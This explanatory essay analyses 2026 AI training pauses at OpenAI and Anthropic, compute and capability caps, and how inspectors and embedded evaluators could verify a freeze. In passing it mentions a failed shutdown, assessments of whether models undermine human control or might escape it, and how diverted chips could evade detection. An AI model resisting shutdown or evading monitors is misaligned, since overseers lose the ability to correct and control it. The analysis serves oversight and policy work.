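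The August pause contrasted with what Anthropic was saying at the time. On 14 August, it published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Some of its RL environments were probably idle that day. A company can consistently believe that its models are safe enough to develop and still close some environments for repair. But anyone following Anthropic's public statements would have thought that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

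### How customers and rivals reacted

Neither company withdrew a product because of its pause. OpenAI said it was continuing work on customer-facing products, and Anthropic's new rules for testers did not apply to customers using released models such as Claude Fable 5. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI's releases had become less frequent than its rivals', but there is no sign that customers left because of the pause. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra was high enough that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan about a week after the model's release. OpenAI did this to protect capacity for existing subscribers.

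This is weak evidence about how customers would react to a long freeze, because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by only weeks. A customer who would wait until September for a better model might switch to a competitor if OpenAI stopped improving its products for a year.

No rival is known to have paused because OpenAI did. The two halts may have overlapped in early August, but Anthropic gave its own incidents as the reason for its pause. It also described its summer measures as pacing within a company, as distinct from pacing across the field, which needs coordination. Altman wrote in August that OpenAI would act unilaterally while the field worked towards shared standards. Neither company made its pause depend on the other's. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, but by then most of the halted training was running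 again.

The US government did not take up the idea either. Days after Astra's release, Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Around the time of OpenAI's second halt, President Trump told reporters the country would not be "putting on brakes".

### Evidence for a longer, joint pause

Some people in the industry took the summer's pauses as proof that restraint was possible. Roon, a commentator on X widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether they were a "success story" for the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and urged companies to act before an accident next time. The statement is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first halt, which probably began before the employees published it at the end of July. But it may have encouraged OpenAI to keep the large run on hold, or Anthropic to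 disclose its own pause.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also welcomed the company's pause. She argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or under compulsion, and does not require a fixed delay. By that test, the failed shutdown in September suggests that OpenAI restarted too soon.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the slowdowns a good first step. But he told Nolan that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. Both companies' conduct supports his view. A rival that had promised to pause whenever OpenAI and Anthropic did would have learned of each company's summer halt only after most of it had ended. In October, it would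 have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed, unless OpenAI had told it privately. It would also have had to rely on both companies' accounts of what had stopped.

Even so, the pauses weaken the claim that competition makes any unilateral stop impossible. Two leading developers halted valuable work for weeks without a promise that others would do the same, and they kept their customers. Pressure from staff may have helped bring about the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused.

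A long joint pause would put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure that neither faced in 2026. Each could resume training as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs, and neither fell far behind a competitor in the meantime. In a joint pause, a company might have to leave a model untrained even after fixing every known fault, because the others had not agreed to resume. The two companies also paused different things, so neither could easily have judged whether the other was doing its share.

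Frontier AI capabilities also kept advancing. If the hold on OpenAI's large training run began with the July shutdown, it lasted 39 days. Less than two weeks after the run restarted, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

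## Would AI capabilities stop rising if large training runs stopped?

AI capabilities would almost certainly keep rising without new large training runs, though probably more slowly. Companies could still find better algorithms, train an existing model further, use more computing power on each answer, write better software around the model, run many copies of it as a team, or have AI do AI research. A cap on training compute could cover further training if its drafters counted every stage, but it would do little about the other five methods.

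### Getting more out of an existing model

Reinforcement learning can make a model much stronger without new pretraining. Kaplan shows this by comparing models' pretraining loss with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index, which combines results from many tests. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

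To cover gains like these, a cap would have to count the computing power used after pre-training, as Scher and colleagues' treaty does, and add it up across successive rounds.

A finished model also performs better when it uses more computing power to answer. It can reason for longer first, or attempt a problem a hundred times and submit the best attempt. A training cap does not count this computing power. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, and attributes it to reasoning models, which developers train to think at length. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had already warned that lawmakers were assuming that bigger pre-training runs led to stronger AI just as companies were turning to reasoning models.

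It also doesn't count better software or teams of agents, since neither changes the model's weights. A company could write a program that lets an existing model test its own work and keep notes on earlier attempts, or split one large job among hundreds of copies of the model. At Anthropic, agents already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

These methods have limits. A hundred attempts help only if somebody can recognise the right one, which is easier to do with a computer program than with a legal strategy. Each extra attempt or agent also needs chips, so a limit on a company's total computing power would restrain these methods, though a limit on training would not.

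### How a fixed cap loses its force

Algorithmic progress is a larger problem for a compute cap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, began by placing 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

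score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

Ho and colleagues then separated the effect of computing power from the effect of better methods:

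C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from using more of it, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share their training methods, so differences in capability should come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly sixfold.

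On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. A little more than half of the usual progress would therefore continue under a fixed cap.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because k comes from only twelve models. The two older Llama families give fourfold and fivefold gains, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, which the researchers distrust. Their full range is from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. The estimate also already includes some of the gains described above, because b includes the effect of anything that raises scores without more training compute, such as better data or longer reasoning.

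If the central estimate is right, a cap of 10^26 FLOP would lose its force quickly.

| Time after the cap begins | Compute that would match a 10^26 FLOP run using today's methods | Cap needed to hold capability still |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One year | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

By the third year, the cap would be below what sixteen H100 chips can compute in a year, and sixteen is the most that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. At the threefold annual rate they use, the cap would take nearly five years to fall that far. At a fiftyfold rate, it would have to fall to 2 × 10^24 FLOP after one year.

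A cap of 10^26 FLOP might not restrain some leading developers even at the start. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent capability gains, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on those estimates could set a limit that many frontier models already fall under.

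backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In backslashN's account, the plan assumes that developers can safely publish their algorithms because inspectors will be watching every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need much less compute than outsiders thought, smaller and unwatched clusters may soon be large enough. Another commenter replied that Kaplan was describing most of the year's models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26.

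### Would better methods keep coming without large experiments?

The sixfold estimate comes from years when developers were also training ever larger models. Some methods are worthwhile only at large scale, and a company that could no longer do large runs would gain less from them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25.

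Davidson nevertheless expects the effect to be small if training compute stays constant. Companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training compute grows little in that time. Even in a hypothetical example where two models are a year apart, holding compute constant only reduces the gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. This suggests efficiency would keep improving if training compute were frozen at today's level. The reasoning applies less well to the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would cut the largest runs to 10^24 FLOP, because some recent methods might be of little use at that scale.

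Researchers also need computing power to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that makes the speed of software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By this formula, if a ban on large experiments cut a company's research compute to a tenth and its staff stayed the same, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of its former speed.

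A cap on the size of each training run would not by itself slow the search for better algorithms. A company could spend the same computing power on many smaller experiments, much as OpenAI's researchers seem to have moved to other models when OpenAI restricted Astra. To slow the search, governments would have to limit the total computing power used for research or restrict the research directly.

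### AI doing AI research

The labour in that formula can come from AI as well as people. A small team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was already speeding up the company's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If METR is right about compute, a rule that only stopped training compute from growing faster would not have prevented the acceleration.

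The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. The tests cover tasks with clear answers, and the newest models are close to the maximum score on many of the tests.

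Some of the missing evidence is directly relevant to a freeze. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through the review, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

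Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration comes from that extra computing power. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments are separate from the run that produces a finished model. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The public cannot check how likely that is, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks that METR saw.

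Developers' internal use of existing models is therefore the hardest case for a freeze. An Anthropic engineer who asks Claude to speed up a training program is running inference, just like a customer who asks Claude to speed up a website. Both can use the same model and chips with almost the same instructions, so an inspector who knew only that the chips were running inference could not tell the two jobs apart. The inspector would have to examine the work itself, or at least know who ordered it and why. Banning only employees' use would also leave a gap, because outside customers can do AI research too.

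Under the formula that Tadepalli uses, if existing models doubled a company's research labour and its research compute stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. To cancel out this gain, a government would have to cut the company's research compute by about 57 percent. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code does not mean proportionally more progress, but a doubling of effective labour is a plausible assumption.

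A freeze would also weaken the AI Futures Project's milder rule, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. That rule holds research back as long as newer models keep appearing. During a freeze none would, so after nine months researchers could use the best model in existence.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their computing power. The company has published its own first set of figures. Publishing such figures regularly would show whether automated research was growing during a freeze, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to allow.

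### Would capabilities jump when a pause ended?

Hassabis's objection that chips would keep improving during a ten-year moratorium is a version of what researchers call the overhang argument. According to this argument, developers accumulate chips and ideas they are not allowed to use during a pause, and capabilities jump when the pause ends and they use everything at once. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that someone could leak or steal unused algorithms during the pause, or that a company could break the agreement and catch up very quickly.

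Computing power and better methods could build up substantially during a pause. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the computing power available for training quadrupled during a one-year pause and methods improved sixfold, the first run after the pause could have 4 × 6 = 24 times as much effective compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that would add about 0.53 units of capability, close to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

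But 0.53 units is roughly what developers would have gained in an ordinary year. In this example, the jump only brings capabilities back to where they would have been without a pause, and everyone has had an extra year to prepare. The danger is that the gains arrive all at once, so safety researchers can't study the models in between. More developers may also be close to the frontier by then, as Hassabis feared.

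Keeping existing AI in use would probably make the build-up of hardware worse. Customers would keep paying for chatbots and coding assistants, and companies would buy chips to serve them. Companies could then switch many of those chips to training as soon as the pause ended. If governments shut existing AI down, companies would have much less reason to buy the chips.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They also point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. Companies that move computing power from capabilities to safety can move it back, and companies that have to wait before using a new, stronger model have already built it.

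Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they let effective compute double every six months, developers would need more than two years to work through a 24-fold build-up, provided that no more accumulated in the meantime. This would work only if limits stayed in force after the pause ended. If a conditional pause lapsed when one company withdrew, there would be no gradual restart, and its members would race to use the build-up.

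Limits on chips, like those in Scher and colleagues' treaty, address Hassabis's objection more directly. But researchers could still accumulate ideas, and if those ideas made algorithms six times more efficient each year, even sixteen chips could eventually do a great deal. Larsen and colleagues would favour a limit on pre-training much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms, which in practice means restricting research.

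The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a ten-year pause that does not cover chips and research than against a pause of a few months. At the rates in the example, a six-month pause would build up about a fivefold gain in effective compute.

### Capping capability instead of compute

A cap on what models can do would not need constant lowering as algorithms improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes something close to this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity (another way of expressing pretraining loss) and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test data.

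A loss limit would cover better pre-training methods as well as bigger runs. It would also account for sudden changes in how fast loss falls. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

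But a loss limit would miss any capabilities gained after pre-training, such as those that separate o3 from GPT-4.5. Kaplan worries that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build stronger AI despite the limit.

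Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Even when developers are honest, their figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token and would make its models look closer to any limit. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

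Tests of finished systems could in principle cover all six routes, because testers could include the extra training, the long reasoning, the software and the team of agents. Their main disadvantage is that inspectors can run them only once a model exists, whereas they can calculate a training run's compute before it begins. By the time of the test, the company has already built the forbidden model, and somebody could steal it.

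A single score can also hide differences between abilities. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test involving images, than their overall capability predicted. A model with an unremarkable average could therefore be excellent at AI research, the ability that matters most in a freeze. When the researchers simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, their method usually needed two to three months to detect it. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time.

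| What the cap limits | What it would cover | What it would miss | When inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | Large runs, and further training if the rule counts it | Better algorithms, longer reasoning, software, agents and AI-led research | Before the run |
| Total research compute | Experiments and AI-led research, if inspectors can identify them | Better methods that need few experiments | Continuously |
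| Pretraining loss | Bigger runs and better pre-training methods | Everything after pre-training | After pre-training |
| Measured capability | All six routes, if the tests are good enough | Hidden or untested abilities | After the model exists |

Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. For a freeze, governments could use compute limits to prevent dangerous training runs and capability tests to decide when to lower those limits. Testers would need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could mistake its faster progress for a single jump when Mythos appeared.

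## Could each company check that the others had stopped?

Inspectors with access to a rival's data centres could probably catch it using most of its chips for forbidden training, but nobody yet has a tested way to catch a rival that diverts a small share of them. This is a particular problem for a pause that keeps existing AI running, because the data centres would stay busy, and the chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train models. A total shutdown would be much easier to check, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off.

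Reinforcement learning looks especially similar to ordinary use. Much of the work is inference, in which the model attempts tasks, and the weights change only after software has scored the attempts. A chip does the same thing whether the model is writing a program for a customer or as a practice exercise. Only what happens to the program afterwards differs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on detecting large pre-training runs, but notes that governments might later have to monitor inference and post-training too.

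### What a small diversion could train

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. The chips together perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 29 days. If the company used only 5 percent of the chips for training and served customers with the rest, the same run would take about 19 months.

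| Share of chips diverted | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 20 percent | 20,000 | 5 months | 35 hours |
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 19 months | 6 days |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 8 years | 29 days |

If a company used its whole fleet for a training run above a 10^26 FLOP limit, the violation would be easy to notice, because its customers would lose their service. Inspectors could use crude checks, but they would need to make them every week or two to stop the run before it finished. If the company diverted only 5 percent of its fleet, inspectors would have many months, but they would need very precise measurements to account for more than 95 percent of the fleet's work. A fleet that runs at 42 percent of its top speed instead of 40 does 5 percent more work, and customer demand probably varies by more than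 that between day and night.

Better algorithms would leave inspectors less time to detect a prohibited training run. If methods became six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, 5 percent of the fleet could then match today's 10^26 FLOP run in about three months. The 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose is even harder to enforce, since the same 5 percent would exceed it within a week. An inspector who came once a month could easily miss such a run, though one run would not necessarily produce a dangerous model.

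### What inspectors could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes two checks that inspectors must make. They must confirm that a company's declared work is what the company says it is, and that the company does no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include the 19-month run above but not the six-day one.

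| Method | What inspectors observe | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers | Where chips are and who owns them | Site counts could start at once; older chips are harder to trace |
| Power and network data | Electricity use, and data passing between chips | Needs research, and perhaps millions of devices |
| Workload classification | Whether a job is training or inference | Mostly needs years of research |
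| Features built into chips | A chip's own record of its work | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Resident inspectors | Records, staff and models inside a company | Limited versions began in 2026 |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Ready |
| Tests of released models | Abilities on sale to customers | Ready, though the tests are imperfect |

The first step has to be a register of chips. Companies would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, while several sites can train one model together. Timed signals between a chip and servers around the world could also verify the chip's location, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake its replies.

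A company could then log every job, and inspectors could add up the hours to see whether enough remained unexplained for a forbidden run. They could also check the log against power meters. If a site uses more electricity than its declared jobs need, or if those jobs run suspiciously slowly, the chips may be doing something else. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates are imprecise and best suit an agreement that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work. They expect the method to be most useful early on, before better algorithms make a small amount of computing power dangerous.

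Network equipment could provide a second check, since chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than a chatbot sends to its users. Recording all of this traffic would require new hardware, and inspectors could not read encrypted traffic without the key. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections instead. In their example, 128 chips can communicate with each other at high speed, but their link to the outside can carry little more than text. The group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. The limit would work less well against reinforcement learning, because the model's practice attempts are text, though the chips would still have to receive the updated weights.

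Inspectors could also classify a job by rerunning random parts of it and checking that they got roughly the result the company had declared. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A dishonest company might submit records of work it had never done, and researchers have not finished developing tests for such fakes.

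Chips could in principle keep the records themselves. Some already have secure boot, which lets them run only approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test without showing each other their data. The UK AI Security Institute has tried Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Attaching a separate tamper-proof processor to existing chips may be quicker. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

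Anthropic has built a prototype of another tool, FlashProve, which uses cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to verify compliance with pacing requirements. During a freeze, for instance, customers could confirm that they were still using a registered older model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that overhead is all computing work, proving one answer in every thousand would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the computing needed to serve customers. The proofs would not reveal what the company's other chips were doing.

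Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done, so employees may be the best source of evidence for now. Inspectors could accept anonymous reports, offer rewards and meet staff regularly in person. They could also interview staff, since people who intend to keep a secret may still contradict one another. These methods work best when many people know about a violation and few are loyal enough to hide it. As AI does more of the work in training models, fewer people will need to know about a violation.

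Outsiders can test a released model without any special access, and an unexplained improvement would be suspicious. But they would learn nothing about a stronger model that the company kept for its own researchers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that safety tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

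### Embedded evaluators

An inspector working inside a company can combine several of these methods by reading the records, asking engineers about them and seeing which models staff use. In September 2026, Amodei proposed such embedded evaluators for every frontier company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei called this the "key step" for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

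Bank supervisors, however, have legal authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

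The evaluators' lack of authority matters less for a conditional pause than for regulation, because rivals mainly need someone to tell them what is happening. If a company sent its evaluators away, the others could assume it had not paused. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The shortage of staff is a more serious problem. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic in the autumn used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is very few people to account for what a large fleet of chips is doing.

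Anthropic has since gone further than its rivals. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and had opened talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the companies they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace.

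The evaluators can criticise Anthropic, as METR did in November over the warning threshold for automated research, but Anthropic can still remove confidential information from their reports. After the redactions to its study of AI-led research, METR could tell readers that evidence was missing but not show them what it was. Anyone verifying a pause would also need figures on how a company uses its computing power. METR had planned to check these, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review.

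Altman had also promised in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a narrower task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months |
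| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers one run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), one limit is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk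 to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the restriction most damaging to a freeze. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a company that broke a freeze would probably do so with such a model. Transluce would report its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals would not see that report.

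METR's task is the most useful precedent because METR will examine saved copies of a model, and records of the model's attempts, from a large RL run. This kind of training is the hardest to recognise from outside. But OpenAI has told METR about that run, and an inspector checking a pause would also have to look for undisclosed runs. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had stopped without revealing either's secrets. Neither company has announced that it will ask METR to do this.

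Google and Meta have also accepted outside scrutiny, at least briefly. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered a single month and examined whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape their control. Google has also agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord, but an auditor of internal controls would not necessarily count chips or examine training runs.

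Some evaluators think the companies are not ready for verification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that their safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. A freeze would avoid part of this problem, since "we have trained nothing above 10^26 FLOP" is a far more precise claim than "our models are safe". Cotra's case for publishing evidence would still apply, because rivals would need a way to judge the evaluators' work.

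### Hidden training, trade secrets and borders

Sceptics point out that AI training is easier to hide than missiles are, as Anthropic conceded in its June call for verification. Supporters of verification answer that frontier training has needed thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can trace from the factory. This argument becomes weaker as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training across many places. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even relatively small data centres, because a developer could combine several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large run. In the example above, 5,000 chips are 5 percent of one company's fleet.

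A second objection is that an inspector who learns enough to recognise forbidden training may also learn how a rival builds its models. Monitoring devices could also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet simple, openly published designs for the devices, and that tests of a rival's model reveal only a little information, such as whether it passed. Companies could escort inspectors, as countries do in nuclear arms control. These precautions would reduce leaks but not rule them out. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that companies may let an evaluator see their secrets but not publish them, in which case rivals would have to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

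The objection that states will not admit inspectors is harder to answer. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already have the political will, so they explain what inspectors could do once admitted, but not how to get states to admit them. Baker and colleagues argue that a severe enough scare can bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did with the United States and the Soviet Union. Until then, intelligence agencies could look for violations without permission, though other countries might not believe their reports.

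So far, cooperation between the United States and China has been much more limited. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline would not give either country access to the other's data centres. American companies could start checking one another without a treaty, but that would not meet the conditions that Hassabis and Anthropic set, because both involve other countries.

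## When does a promise to pause if others pause hold?

A promise to pause if others pause holds only when each company expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Even a company that could check on its rivals might prefer to keep racing. If racing while the others pause would be too dangerous to be worthwhile, companies mainly need to convince one another that they will stop. But if a company would do best by racing while the others pause, a promise achieves little unless rivals would quickly notice a breach and could penalize it.

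### Two games

People who argue about a pause usually have one of two games in mind. In both, two companies choose at the same time whether to pause or race. The value of each outcome to a company combines profit and safety, and the values here are invented.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
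| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and score 1 each, although both would have preferred a joint pause, which gives them 3 each. In July 2026, Axios described the leading laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

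In the assurance game, the danger of disaster reduces the value of racing alone to 2, so a company now prefers to do whatever its rival does. Suppose it thinks the rival will pause with probability p. Pausing is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is at least as good when 3p ≥ 1 + p, or p ≥ 1/2. Two companies that would both prefer a joint pause may therefore still race, because each thinks the other will probably race.

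Hassabis's and Amodei's statements at Davos fit either game, since a joint pause beats a joint race in both. The games differ in whether a company would secretly carry on once it was sure that everyone else had stopped, and no company has a reason to admit that it would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's or company's interest, because advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and because racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Even if this is right, it helps only if the people running the companies believe it.

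*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how the level of danger could determine the kind of game that companies are playing. In its model, two firms develop a technology until each stops for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Only development creates the danger, and a firm that has stopped still earns money from what it has built, much as it would under a freeze that kept existing AI in use.

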